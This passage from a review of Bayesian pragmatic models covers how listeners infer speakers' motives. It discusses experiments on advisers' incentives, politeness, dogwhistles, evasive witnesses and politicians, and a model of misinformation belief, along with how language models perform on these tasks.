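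The first experiment tested these predictions with 626 people in the United States. They imagined that a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner had recommended a credit card and would get a bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000 if the participant signed up. Similar scenarios involved an estate agent and a doctor. Participants judged how good each option was, and rated how selfish each adviser was and how attractive each bonus would be. Larger bonuses made them more sceptical, but less so when they thought the adviser was benevolent. The correlation between the model's average predictions and participants' average judgments was at least 0.94 in every scenario.

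However, a much simpler rule with no parameters to fit did just as well. It subtracts the adviser's incentive from her benevolence. The rule and the model each explained about 32 percent of the variation in individual answers, and the rule had the better AIC score. The model was better only at predicting how the effect of a bonus varied across advisers.

Oktar and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, with 555 people, in which the adviser and the listener gained together. For example, the credit card company split the bonus equally between them. Larger bonuses now increased trust, as the model predicts, whereas the rule still predicts a decrease. For the credit card, the rule's predictions correlated with people's judgments at −0.59 and the model's at 0.96. People could have added the incentive in this experiment and subtracted it in the first, but to know which to do, they would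 have to understand how the incentive affected the advice.

The researchers made the advisers' motives unusually easy to understand. They explained the shared rewards, tested participants on them, corrected those who were wrong, and excluded 83 people who still didn't understand. Participants also compared all the bonuses and advisers side by side. The experiments are good evidence that people can use information about motives sensibly when they are given it, but they provide much less evidence about whether people would have looked for the motive themselves.

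### The same tests for language models

In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the first set of scenarios to ten language models. They asked each one how far it trusted each adviser, how attractive each incentive was and how good the recommended option was, then compared the third answer with what Oktar's model predicts from the first two. The correlation was 0.91 for GPT-4o and between 0.79 and 0.88 for three other large models. Three models that reason at length before answering had lower correlations, about 0.7 for OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

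The results were far worse with real advertising. Wu and colleagues removed the product names from transcripts of 300 sponsored segments in YouTube videos and asked three of the models the same questions. No correlation was above 0.2. When they added a one-sentence instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives, most correlations rose, but the highest was only 0.31. Shorter transcripts generally gave better results than longer ones, which suggests that the other material in an advertisement makes it harder for the models to account for the speaker's motive.

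These models are all old now, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones. The YouTube test also measures consistency with a prediction based only on trust and incentives, rather than accuracy. A model that learned something useful about a product from the transcript would have reason to depart from that prediction. Because every channel had a sponsor, motives may also have varied less than in the invented scenarios.

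### Kindness can make a speaker less informative

In Oktar's experiments, people gave more weight to advice from those who cared about them. But a speaker who cares about the listener's feelings may give him less information. A friend who praises every poem he shows her is like the seller who calls everything good, so the calculation in the market example also applies to her.

Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, in *Talking with tact*, model politeness as a balance between informing the listener and making him feel good. Let φ (phi) be the weight the speaker gives to informing him, and let V(s) be how pleasant state s is for him. Leaving out costs, her utility is

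U(u; s, φ) = φ × log L0(s | u) + (1 − φ) × Σₛ′ L0(s′ | u) × V(s′)

The second term is how pleasant a literal listener will expect the truth to be after hearing u. Suppose a poem can deserve 0, 1, 2 or 3 hearts, all equally likely beforehand, and V is the number it deserves. This poem deserves 0. If the speaker says "terrible", the listener will know the poem deserves 0 hearts, and the utility is zero. "Not amazing" rules out only 3 hearts, so the listener will expect 1 on average, and the utility is 1 − 2.1φ. The speaker will therefore prefer "not amazing" to "terrible" if φ is below about 0.48. If false statements carry only a finite penalty, a speaker who cares enough about the listener's feelings may tell a white lie and call the poem good.

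The listener can treat φ as the speaker's type and infer it together with the quality of the poem. If he already knows that the poem is terrible and she calls it "good", he can infer that she wanted to be kind. If he instead knows that she is always blunt, he can infer that the poem is good. Yoon and colleagues tested the model on people's inferences about how a speaker's goals, her words and the truth are related.

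*Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version of the model, in which the speaker wants to make a good impression as well as to inform the listener and be kind. To make a good impression, she has to consider what he will infer about her motives from her choice of words. According to Linglib's summary, 202 people chose what a speaker would say about performances worth between 0 and 3 hearts. When the speaker wanted to be both informative and kind, participants chose more negated phrases for the worst performances than when she had only one of these aims. By saying "It wasn't amazing", she admits that something was wrong without saying how much, and lets the listener see that she was trying to spare him.

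### Weakening the evidence to look neutral

A persuasive speaker also has reason to care what the listener infers about her. In the earlier example with two documents, suppose the buyer thinks the dealer is equally likely to have picked one at random or to have picked the better one. If she shows the strongest document, worth +2, his belief that she picked the better one rises to 0.64. If she shows the weakest, it falls to 0.2. Strong evidence makes her look biased because a biased dealer shows it more often than one who picks at random.

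In a single exchange, the speaker should still show the +2, because it raises the listener's belief in her claim to 0.73 despite his suspicion, while a +1 lowers it to 0.33. Showing weaker evidence makes sense only if she has some other reason to care about her reputation, such as needing him to believe her again.

In *Stronger evidence isn't always better*, Perfors, Navarro and Shafto (2018) asked whether people weaken their evidence in this way. In the first study, 566 people imagined being journalists writing about climate change or a local political candidate. They saw 5, 10 or 15 interviewees. One interviewee was only 4 percent confident that climate change was real and caused by humans, or that they would vote for the candidate, and the rest were between 90 and 96 percent confident. Participants could include up to three interviewees in the article.

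Most people included the dissenter, and they did so just as often with 15 interviewees as with five. Three interviewees from the majority would have had an average confidence of about 93 percent, while two from the majority plus the dissenter would have averaged 63. The average across all interviewees was 75 percent when there were five and 87 when there were 15, so including the dissenter brought the article closer to the average in the smallest group but took it much further away in the largest.

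In the second study, 571 people read such an article and judged its author. They most often called the author biased when all the interviewees agreed, and impartial when the article included the dissenter. Perfors and colleagues suggest that communicators may anticipate this reaction, and that the behaviour of both sides, though sensible for each person, gives readers a distorted picture.

The second study supports the claim that people infer a biased source from one-sided evidence. The first is weaker evidence about why communicators chose as they did. Its instructions reminded them that they wanted to be a trusted news source. They may also have included the dissenter because they thought journalists should, or because they wanted readers to know that somebody disagreed. Progressives left the dissenter out of the article about climate change more often than out of the one about the candidate.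 This suggests that people also considered what they already knew about the topic, or what readers would expect from a fair article on it.

### When suspicion and deception feed each other

When a speaker plans for the listener's suspicion, the listener can take that planning into account. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, simulate this with a buyer who communicates through her choices. She first picks an apple or an orange, and the distance she walks to it lowers her payoff. A seller watches, infers which fruit she prefers and sets the prices for a second round. Her values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

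Suppose the apple is one step away and the orange nine, and the buyer values them at 0.5 and 9.5. A naive buyer tends to choose the orange, which gives her 0.5 after subtracting a point per step, while the apple gives her −0.5. But if the seller sees her walk nine steps for an orange, he will infer that it is worth at least nine to her and charge almost that much. A more sophisticated buyer foresees this and takes the apple, giving up one point now to get a cheaper orange later.

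A more sophisticated seller knows that when the apple is this close, a deceptive buyer will take it regardless of which fruit she prefers. He therefore learns nothing about her tastes from that choice and ignores it when setting his prices. If she walks to the more distant fruit, he takes this as very strong evidence that she wants it. The buyer at the next level knows all this but can do little more to mislead him, and mostly behaves like the deceptive buyer two levels below her.

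In the earlier two-card game, adding layers of reasoning could keep reversing both players' choices indefinitely. Here the reversals taper off, partly because a misleading choice has a downside for the buyer and partly because she cannot manipulate a seller who ignores her choice. Alon and colleagues suggest that deeper reasoning has diminishing returns in settings like this one. They did not test the model on people, and each player in it always assumes that the other reasons exactly one level less deeply.

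That assumption can hurt the listener when it is wrong. A follow-up study, *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, simulates overcautious players who meet a partner with no hidden plan. They come to believe that the partner is trying to trick them, and they lose as a result. The study suggests that paranoia may result from too much strategic reasoning about other people rather than too little. This is still a hypothesis about simulated players, but the joint inference shows how such suspicion could persist. A listener who gives honest speakers a prior probability of zero can never learn that he has met one, because Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood of any later evidence by that zero.

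### Words that only some hearers decode

So far, all listeners have shared the same assumptions about how each type of speaker talks. Dogwhistles work because listeners' assumptions differ. A dogwhistle is an expression that sounds ordinary to most people but reveals the speaker's sympathies to some of them. In the 2003 State of the Union address, President George W. Bush spoke of the "wonder-working power" of the American people's goodness and faith. Many evangelical Christians would recognise the phrase from a hymn, while other listeners would find it only slightly ornate.

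The linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready treat such expressions as signals of the speaker's persona, the kind of person she presents herself as, and analyse them with a relative of RSA. The hearers agree about the literal meaning but have different versions of S1(u | s, t). Suppose a hearer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a politician belongs to some group. If he knows that members use a certain phrase ten times as often as other people, hearing her use it raises that probability to about 71 percent. If he thinks everyone uses it equally often, the probability stays at 20 percent.

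The speaker can therefore reassure her supporters without alarming anyone else. She can also deny having sent a signal, since people outside the group sometimes use the phrase too. Her denial will become less convincing as more people learn the code. If outsiders then stop using the phrase to avoid the association, using it will be even stronger evidence of belonging to the group.

### Are people vigilant by default?

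A listener could apply the joint inference to every statement he hears, but psychologists disagree about whether people routinely do anything like it. In 2010, Sperber and colleagues argued that people have mental mechanisms for "epistemic vigilance", which monitor a speaker's competence and motives. A vigilant listener can still accept almost everything he hears, as long as he stays alert for reasons not to. In Levine's truth-default theory, by contrast, a listener believes what he hears until something triggers suspicion.

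The two views often predict nearly the same beliefs. If 99 percent of speakers are honest, a buyer who does the full calculation believes "good" with probability 0.99, while one who never thinks about motives believes it completely. Believing by default saves effort and loses little accuracy in this case, but the loss would be much larger if 20 percent of speakers were sellers.

Vigilance could also provide the trigger that Levine's theory needs. If only 1 percent of speakers are sellers and only 1 percent of the goods are good, hearing "good" lowers the buyer's belief that the speaker is honest from 0.99 to about 0.5. An implausible claim can raise suspicion even when nearly all speakers are honest. But a listener who is not yet suspicious must already be monitoring something to notice that a claim is implausible or that the speaker stands to gain from it.

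Some evidence for vigilance comes from a game in which two people answer the same questions in turn. The second player sees either the first player's advice or, by spying, her actual answer. *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?* reports that competition between the players encouraged dishonest advice and reduced its influence. Yet suspicion seems to explain only a little of people's reluctance to learn from others. According to Wu and colleagues, who adapted the game for language models, human players moved 34 percent of the way towards advice and 37 percent of the way towards a spied answer. The first player could not distort a spied answer, so players worried mainly about dishonesty should have relied on it much more than on advice.

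Other results suggest that people struggle to stop assuming that a speaker is helpful. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026), in *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, used a version of the rectangle game with four kinds of information provider and found limits in people's ability to reason about random or deliberately misleading clues. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, give the example of a researcher funded by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. Their Bayesian model describes how a listener could guard against such selective truths. But *Under the Influence* (2026), a paper on vigilance in language models, cites a later finding by Fang and colleagues that listeners fail to guard against speakers who exploit their pragmatic inferences.

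The experiments are consistent with listeners who usually believe a speaker at first and adjust sensibly once a motive is visible. Like the marble game, they cannot show how often people notice a motive on their own, because in most of them the researchers announced it. A better test would hide the speaker's incentive where participants could find it, ask them only about her claim, and compare their answers with those of people given no sign of an incentive.

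## Courtrooms, politics and misinformation

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the possible facts, the messages a speaker could send and what each player could win. Nobody sets these for a witness in court or a politician in an interview. Few researchers have tried to apply these models to courtroom or political speech, and those who have come closest had to change the models a good deal.

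### Scoring a witness's answers

At the West Memphis Three murder trials in 1994, the defence called Richard Ofshe, an expert on police coercion, to argue that the police had coerced a defendant's statement. The prosecutor asked how many courts had refused to accept him as an expert. Ofshe replied that in one case a court had rejected "a line of testimony" that depended on his own.

*Strategic Dialogue Assessment* uses Ofshe's testimony to explain why RSA is hard to apply in court. A modeller would need to list the states his answers might describe, such as that no court had ever turned him away, that one had let him testify but not as an expert, or that several had refused him. The transcript doesn't show where this list should end. The modeller would also need a utility function for Ofshe, who gains when the prosecutor loses. Finally, standard RSA has only one listener, but Ofshe was speaking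 to both the prosecutor and the jury.

The researchers therefore score the answers a witness gave instead of trying to predict what he will say. They start from Message Exchange Games, a theory by Nicholas Asher and colleagues in which a third party judges each turn as a jury would. A turn is worth nothing if it contradicts what the speaker said before. Otherwise, its value depends on how coherent and credible it is and whether the speaker can still win. The researchers found credibility and the chance of winning hard to measure. They also noticed that the theory could give the same score to an answer that helped Ofshe and one that hurt him, if both were coherent and sincere.

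Their own method first scores each answer by what it commits the witness to. A helpful commitment adds 1 point of benefit and a neutral one adds 0.5, while a damaging commitment adds 1 point of penalty and failing to answer adds 0.5. The method then adjusts these scores for breaches of Grice's maxims, with weights of 0.4 for irrelevance, 0.4 for lack of clarity and 0.2 for apparent dishonesty. The weights add to the penalty if the answer was helpful. If it was damaging, they add to the benefit, because a vague admission does less harm than a plain one. A witness who contradicts himself also loses a fifth of the benefit he has built up.

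| Witness's answer | Benefit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and clear | 1 | 0 |
| Helpful but unclear | 1 | 0.4 |
| Neutral and clear | 0.5 | 0 |
| No answer | 0 | 0.5 |
| Damaging but unclear | 0.4 | 1 |
| Damaging and clear | 0 | 1 |

These weights can give odd results. Subtracting penalty from benefit gives −0.2 for a damaging admission that is both irrelevant and unclear, but −0.5 for a refusal to answer, so a witness would apparently do better to make the admission than to stay silent. The researchers acknowledge that their numbers are somewhat arbitrary, and they use them to compare answers rather than as absolute values. They also acknowledge that an incriminating answer can receive the same penalty as a minor concession.

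Deciding what an answer commits someone to is also difficult. Under the annotators' instructions, "My company has a Swiss bank account" counts as a commitment to the answer "no", although Bronston's similar remark failed Asher and Lascarides's test for a safe implicature.

### Do the scores predict who wins?

The researchers collected 3,325 question-and-answer pairs from cross-examinations in three American trials: the West Memphis Three case, the O.J. Simpson trial of 1995 and the Enron fraud trial of 2006. Only 74 of the pairs come from Enron. A journalist and two linguistics students labelled about 800 turns, reading them in order and judging them as jurors. All three labelled one cross-examination of about 150 turns before dividing up the rest. On those shared turns, their agreement was 0.59 about the effect of each answer but only 0.29 about who had won each turn, where 1 is perfect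 agreement and 0 is chance level.

The benefit and penalty scores predicted an annotator's own view of who had won a turn 74.6 percent of the time. Their AUC was 0.80, meaning that they ranked a random turn the witness won above a random turn the witness did not win about 80 percent of the time. Guessing would do so half the time. The prediction worked better when annotators said logical argument had decided the turn, and worse when they mentioned emotion or bias.

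This is weaker support than it may seem, because each annotator supplied both the labels behind the scores and the verdict. An annotator who has just marked an answer as damaging to the witness will probably say that the questioner won. The result shows that annotators were fairly consistent, but it doesn't show that the scores capture what persuades a real jury. The researchers say they wanted to identify what shapes each annotator's judgment rather than recover one true outcome.

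They also found that damaging answers and breaches of the maxims were much rarer in direct examination, where lawyers question their own side's witnesses, than in cross-examination. The comparison used only one witness, so it illustrates the difference but doesn't establish how large it usually is.

### Language models in the jury box

Twelve language models did the same task, half of them reasoning at length before answering. The table compares how closely the human annotators agreed with each other and how closely the models, on average, agreed with them. The statistic varies by row, but its maximum is always 1.

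| Judgment | Between people | Models with people |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the answer | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Benefit | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Penalty | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Running balance of benefit and penalty | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| Relevance | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Clarity | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Truthfulness | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The models matched people's judgments about the maxims but did poorly at judging whether an answer helped the witness. Their success with the maxims is partly due to the data. Most answers were relevant and apparently honest, so a model that labeled every answer that way would have agreed with people most of the time.

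Larger models generally did better, but the versions that reasoned at length did not. Their agreement with people about penalties was 0.10 lower on average. In one example, a model's reasoning began with the possibility that Ofshe's reply about the rejected testimony was damaging. It then cited the context he had added to limit the damage, and after several changes the final answer was that the reply was beneficial. The mistake was to treat a less harmful admission as if he had admitted nothing.

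These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are far more capable. Their scores still suggest that recognizing an evasive answer is easier than working out whom the evasion helps.

### Honest or evasive?

People watching a congressional hearing have to judge for themselves whether a witness is being honest, whereas at a trial everyone knows which side called the witness. Ferracane, Durrett and colleagues (2021), in *Did they answer?*, studied how much these judgments differ. They recruited 68 people online to label the first 50 questions and responses from each of 20 hearings in the Congresses of 2013 to 2019.

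The annotators first labeled what the witness had done, then judged why. If he answered, he might have been direct or have said more than necessary to sway his audience. If he shifted to a different question, he might have been correcting a false assumption or dodging. If he said he couldn't answer, he might have been honest or lying. Each of the 1,000 responses received between three and seven sets of labels, for a total of 6,207 sets.

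Ferracane and colleagues counted a label only if at least two annotators had chosen it. Even so, 53.5 percent of the responses had more than one label. Agreement was 0.652 on what the witness had done but only 0.376 on the witness's intent. When John Koskinen, then head of the US tax agency, faced a question about missing emails, he said, "We have never said we would not provide those." An annotator who liked him called this a direct answer, while another who did not quoted it as an example of evasion.

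Observers who jointly infer the state and the speaker's type can disagree about whether a witness is sincere even when they all reason correctly. Suppose evasive witnesses give a certain reply three times as often as sincere ones do. After hearing it, an observer who began with probability 0.8 that the witness is sincere will lower it to 0.57, and one who began at 0.2 will lower it to 0.08. Both give the reply the same weight as evidence, but the first still judges the witness probably sincere, while the second judges him probably evasive.

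If this were the main cause, people's feelings about a witness should largely explain their labels. Ferracane and colleagues asked people about these feelings after every five responses, and found only a weak relationship with the labels (0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1). Agreement was slightly higher within groups of people who had similar feelings. Giving this information to a language model raised its score for predicting the labels from 57.6 to 60.5 out of 100.

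Feelings are a rough substitute for a prior, however, because someone can like a witness and still expect him to dodge. The annotators also reported their feelings after reading the answers, so the answers could have influenced the feelings. Of those who labelled more than one batch, 59 percent changed their rating of a witness at some point. Asking people, before they read anything the witness said, how honest they expect him to be would give a better measure.

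The wording of the responses revealed little about intent. "Yes" was a good sign of a direct answer, but "I", "not" and a question mark were the three features most closely associated with both an honest "can't answer" and a dishonest one. A transcript also leaves out tone and gesture, although these are poor signs of lying.

*SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with a somewhat easier task, classifying the answers American presidents gave in interviews. Each system had to label an answer as clear, ambivalent or a clear refusal, and assign it to one of nine finer categories, such as dodging, deflection or claiming ignorance. The test used 237 questions and answers from 43 interviews. The best scores, out of 1, were 0.89 for clarity and 0.68 for the finer categories. Most of the leading entries relied on recent large language models.

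People also found the finer categories harder. *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), by one of the competing teams, reports that agreement between annotators in the original data was 0.64 for clarity and 0.48 for the nine categories. Even a perfect system would not reveal a motive, because the label "claims ignorance" records what the president said, not whether it was true.

An evasive answer also reveals less when it comes from someone who often avoids questions. Thomas and colleagues cite earlier research in which politicians gave explicit answers to only 39 to 46 percent of interview questions, compared with 70 to 89 percent for other people. If speakers always avoid giving an honest answer that would embarrass them, then by Bayes' rule a missing answer multiplies the probability of an embarrassing truth by 1 divided by the speaker's usual rate of avoidance. That factor is between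 1.6 and 1.9 for the politicians and between 3.3 and 9.1 for the others.

### Trump, Harris and "not certain"

Political loyalty can also affect what people think a statement implies. *Does It Matter What Is Said and Who Said It?* (Gotzner, 2026) reports an online experiment with about 120 Democratic and Republican voters, run on 1 November 2024, four days before the American presidential election. Participants read short statements attributed to Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, each containing a weak adjective such as "likely". For each of 70 adjectives, they said whether the speaker meant to rule out a stronger one, so that "likely" would mean "likely but not certain".

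Participants drew more of these implicatures when the statement came from their own party's candidate, by an average of 14 percentage points across the adjectives. Gotzner had preregistered this prediction. Neither the candidate nor the voter's party made a significant difference overall.

More surprisingly, voters drew more implicatures from both politicians than participants in an earlier study had drawn from the same sentences when an ordinary speaker called John or Mary said them. The difference was 34 percentage points for the voters' own candidate and 19 for the opponent. If distrust simply made people take words literally, voters should have drawn fewer implicatures from the opponent than people draw from a stranger. Gotzner suggests that people expect powerful speakers to imply things deliberately. This is possible, but the two studies tested different people at different times, so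 the experiment is much better evidence for the gap between the candidates than for the gap between politicians and strangers.

It is also unclear whether people who rejected an implicature failed to draw it or understood it but did not believe it. The question was about what the speaker meant, so someone who recognised the implicature but disbelieved it should still have said yes. If participants answered the question as worded, the results suggest that voters drew fewer implicatures from the opponent. But participants could easily have answered a question about Harris's meaning based on their own view of what she said, and Gotzner leaves both possibilities open.

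RSA doesn't distinguish between them either, because its equations give only the listener's final belief, not the mental steps that lead to it. Gotzner, however, describes RSA as predicting that a listener first generates the implicature and then cancels it if the speaker lacks knowledge.

RSA predicts that the direction of a speaker's interests should affect how listeners interpret her words. As with the bumper sticker about Israeli voters, "likely" should strongly suggest "not certain" when the candidate would rather have said "certain", and much less when she has a reason to play something down. The experiment compared allies with opponents, but it didn't compare statements the speaker would benefit from exaggerating with statements she would benefit from understating. Its results are consistent with voters generally trusting their own party's candidate more, and they don't show whether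 voters worked out what either candidate stood to gain from a particular word.

### A model of the misinformed reader

Madhyastha extends RSA to false claims in the news, and asks who is likely to believe them. His paper, which he calls a work in progress, proposes a Bounded Pragmatic Listener: a version of L1 with limited attention and memory. It considers only two states, that a claim is true or that it is false, and combines two quantities to reach a belief:

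belief in w after hearing u ∝ Ŝ(u | w) × P̃(w)

Here w is the state, Ŝ is the listener's rough estimate of how likely a speaker is to make the claim in that state, and P̃ is a simplified prior. Three settings determine how rough the estimate is and how much the prior leaves out.

The first is recursion depth. Depths 0 and 1 correspond to L0 and L1, and a listener at depth 2 also considers what the speaker wants people to think others believe. A claim's own depth is the number of reports of speech or belief nested inside it. "Unemployment is at 2%" has depth 0, and "Senator X claims unemployment is at 2%" has depth 1. A listener uses at most one layer more than the claim's depth. Unlike players in the cognitive hierarchy, these listeners don't consider a mixture of shallower thinkers.

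Prior compression represents how far a busy reader replaces detailed knowledge of a source with a vague impression. If c is the setting for prior compression and g is the source's credibility from 0 to 1, the simplified prior is

P̃(w) = g × (c × P(w) + 1/2) / (c + 1) + (1 − g) / 2

A high c compresses the listener's original prior P(w) only slightly, while a low c pulls it towards 1/2. Suppose a speaker's claims have been true 20 percent of the time. With c at 1 and full credibility, the listener gives the next claim a starting probability of 0.35. If credibility falls to zero, that probability rises to 0.5. Madhyastha describes this as distrust turning into agnosticism, but it makes the listener more willing to believe a known liar after deciding that he has no credibility.

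The last setting is the size of an availability sample. Instead of calculating how likely a claim is, the listener recalls N claims and estimates from those. Emotional, recent and often repeated claims are more likely to come to mind. If Q(uᵢ) is the chance of recalling claim uᵢ, the estimate is

Ŝ(u | w) = average of S(uᵢ | w) / Q(uᵢ) over the N recalled claims

Madhyastha says that a small sample gives vivid claims too much influence, and that this explains why people tend to believe what they have heard many times. The printed equation doesn't have this effect because it divides by Q, a standard correction for uneven sampling that cancels the extra influence on average. The claim being judged, u, also doesn't appear on the right-hand side. As N grows, the estimate approaches 1 in both states, so the listener learns nothing from the claim.

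Madhyastha's explanation of repetition also conflicts with Bayes' rule. He argues that repetition raises the estimated probability of hearing a claim if it is false, and that the listener then believes the claim more. Under Bayes' rule, the listener should believe it less, since evidence that is more likely under a hypothesis supports that hypothesis. Later in the paper, he uses the same quantity correctly to explain why a listener rejects false claims.

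### How well does it detect false claims?

Madhyastha tested the model on 5,000 claims from each of two collections, LIAR and MultiFC. LIAR contains short political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact has graded from "true" to "pants on fire". MultiFC contains claims from 26 fact-checking sites. Nine simulated listeners with different settings judged each claim, and a statistical classifier learned to predict the fact-checkers' verdicts from a summary of the listeners' beliefs.

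The AUC was 0.930 on LIAR and 0.840 on MultiFC. A simple baseline that used surface features of the claim and information about its source did better on MultiFC, with 0.879. Adding the listeners' beliefs to this baseline left its AUC unchanged but raised its F1 from 0.439 to 0.517. F1 depends on how many claims of one kind a method finds and how many it labels wrongly.

The baseline scored a perfect 1.000 on LIAR, which Madhyastha recognises as an artefact. LIAR includes a count of each speaker's earlier false and partly false statements, and PolitiFact supplied both these counts and the verdicts to be predicted. He sets the baseline aside and treats 0.930 as the best meaningful result, because his model uses the history only to form a compressed prior.

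Compressing the priors doesn't solve the problem because, if credibility and c are the same for all speakers, every prior moves closer to 1/2 but the speakers stay in the same order, and AUC depends only on order. The model also uses the number of a speaker's false statements as its measure of repetition, so the same history is counted twice.

*Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (2017), the paper that introduced the collection, warns that the counts include the statement under test. Anyone using them for prediction has to subtract it first. Leaving it in would hardly matter for a politician with 150 graded statements, but if a speaker has only one, a count of one false statement shows that the statement under test is false. Madhyastha's paper doesn't mention subtracting it. The MultiFC figure is therefore a better guide to what the model can do, and on MultiFC the model added little to simpler information.

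Madhyastha also removed or relaxed the limits one at a time and measured how well a listener's belief correlated with the verdict. The correlation was 0.526 for the normal model. Raising the depth from 1 to 2 made no difference, and increasing the sample from 25 to 1,000 raised the correlation by 0.002. Nearly removing prior compression lowered it to 0.462, so he concludes that compression is the one component that matters. But a literal listener with just as little compression and a sample of 1,000 scored 0.527. Compression seems to help only in combination with some of the other settings, and the tests don't show why.

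### Is a little suspicion worse than none?

The paper's most striking result concerns claims that report what someone else has said or believes. The table gives each listener's average error, the distance between its belief and the verdict (1 for true, 0 for false). The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by the number of claims in each.

| Listener's depth | 4,573 unattributed claims | 427 attributed claims | All 5,000 |
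|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.410 | 0.450 | 0.413 |
| 1 | 0.408 | 0.510 | 0.417 |
| 2 | 0.440 | 0.340 | 0.431 |

On the attributed claims, the depth-1 listener did worse than the literal listener, and slightly worse than one that assigned every claim a probability of 0.5. Madhyastha concludes that partial awareness of a speaker's intentions is worse than none. He warns that teaching people to notice who made a claim, but not to question that person's motives, could make them easier to deceive.

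He explains the result with the example of a senator who asserts that scientists reject climate change. The literal listener ignores the attribution. The listener at depth 1 takes the assertion as weak evidence, since people usually say what they believe. The listener at depth 2 asks why the senator would say this and realises that he is being deceptive.

The equations don't contain that last step. Madhyastha says the language-model version includes an honest or deceptive speaker type, but he gives no equation for it and no test of the model without it. More rounds of reasoning alone don't make a listener suspicious, because the listener can conclude that someone is lying only if the model gives some probability to speakers who lie. In the cookie example, an extra round of reasoning about a cooperative speaker only made the listener more confident in the implicature.

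The figures for unattributed claims also suggest that something other than depth differed between the listeners. Under the paper's rule, listeners at depths 1 and 2 both use one layer on such claims, so their errors should be equal, but they were 0.408 and 0.440. The nine simulated listeners also differed in prior compression and sample size, which may explain the difference.

A simpler explanation would also fit the pattern in the table. If the listener at depth 2 was more inclined to disbelieve everything, and most of the attributed claims were false, it would do well on those and badly on the rest. The paper's significance tests don't help decide between the explanations, because they compare each listener's errors on the two kinds of claim rather than testing whether the listener at depth 1 did significantly worse than the one at depth 0 on the same claims.

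This result differs from the paradox that Madhyastha's model originally predicted, which was that deeper reasoners would be more vulnerable to depth-2 claims such as "Everyone knows officials believe unemployment data is fabricated". His sample contained no depth-2 claims, and the deepest reasoner did best on the attributed claims it did contain.

The program determined a claim's depth by counting words such as "says", "claims" and "believes". This test is crude because a phrase like "Says taxes have doubled" could be an editor's summary of what a speaker said, with no second person whose motives a reader should consider. Madhyastha acknowledges that a proper analysis of sentence structure would be better.

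### Adding a language model

Another version used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro for several parts of the calculation. Gemini described the kind of source behind a claim, rated how memorable the claim was, and listed other claims that an average reader might recall, marking each as true or false. On the same 50 claims from LIAR, this version reached an AUC of 0.868, compared with 0.695 for the original.

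Madhyastha's strongest finding, in his view, is that Gemini tended to recall a higher proportion of other false claims when a claim was false (r = 0.562), although it wasn't given the verdict. He takes this as support for the availability mechanism. But LIAR had been public since 2017, so PolitiFact's verdicts may have been in Gemini's training data. Gemini may also have had enough information about the subjects to identify a false claim directly. A baseline that only asked Gemini whether each claim was true would have shown how much the model's equations contributed. Gemini's estimates of each source's reliability on the topic had essentially no correlation with the verdicts (r = −0.048), so that part of the model didn't help separate true claims from false ones here.

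A larger test of this kind might show that the method is useful for fact-checking, but it wouldn't show that the model describes people. Madhyastha set out to explain which readers believe false claims, but no readers took part. A good model of a gullible reader should make the same mistakes as that reader, so high accuracy could even count against it. To test the warning about media literacy, researchers would need to measure people's depth of reasoning separately, then have them judge the same claims with and without an attribution.

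### Alternatives, motives and truth

Each of these projects has to supply things that laboratory games provide in advance, including a list of what the speaker could have said. In the cookie example, adding "some but not all" with no utterance cost was enough to remove the implicature. Ofshe could have answered the prosecutor in many ways, and a modeller who leaves out a natural one may get the wrong inference from the answer he gave. A modeller could ask a language model for alternatives, much as Madhyastha asked Gemini for remembered claims, but the prediction would then depend on which alternatives the language model suggested.

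People can judge whether an answer helped without a list of possible answers, but only after someone has given that answer. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* suggests that a future RSA speaker could choose answers by maximising total benefit minus total penalty. That speaker would again need a list to choose from.

A speaker's motive is hard to specify even when it is clear which side the speaker is on. Ofshe's admission that a court had rejected testimony hurt his standing as an expert, but it could also have made him look sincere, since a witness is unlikely to invent something that damages him. Whether he gained or lost depends on how much he valued the point at issue, his credibility for the rest of the trial and his reputation after it. If modellers can choose these values after reading the transcript, they can make almost any answer look rational. They need to fix the values beforehand,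 or estimate them from some of a witness's answers and test them on others.

Finally, researchers often can't find out what was true. In the marble game, they knew how many red marbles the sender had drawn, but a trial verdict doesn't establish which answers were honest. Two juries can also disagree, as when a criminal jury acquitted Simpson in 1995 and a civil jury found him liable for the same deaths in 1997. In the hearings study, nobody established whether the witnesses who said they couldn't answer were lying, so researchers can't tell whether the trusting or the suspicious annotators judged better.

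Fact-checkers rate only the claims they choose to check. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) points out that PolitiFact may examine a speaker's controversial false statements and ignore many uncontroversial true ones. Her record will then look less accurate than her ordinary speech, and a listener who uses it as a prior will trust her too little. The verdicts also rate whether a statement is true, not whether the speaker believed it. A politician who repeats a mistaken statistic in good faith gets the same "false" rating as one who made it up, so a model trained on these labels has no direct evidence for telling an honest mistake from a lie.
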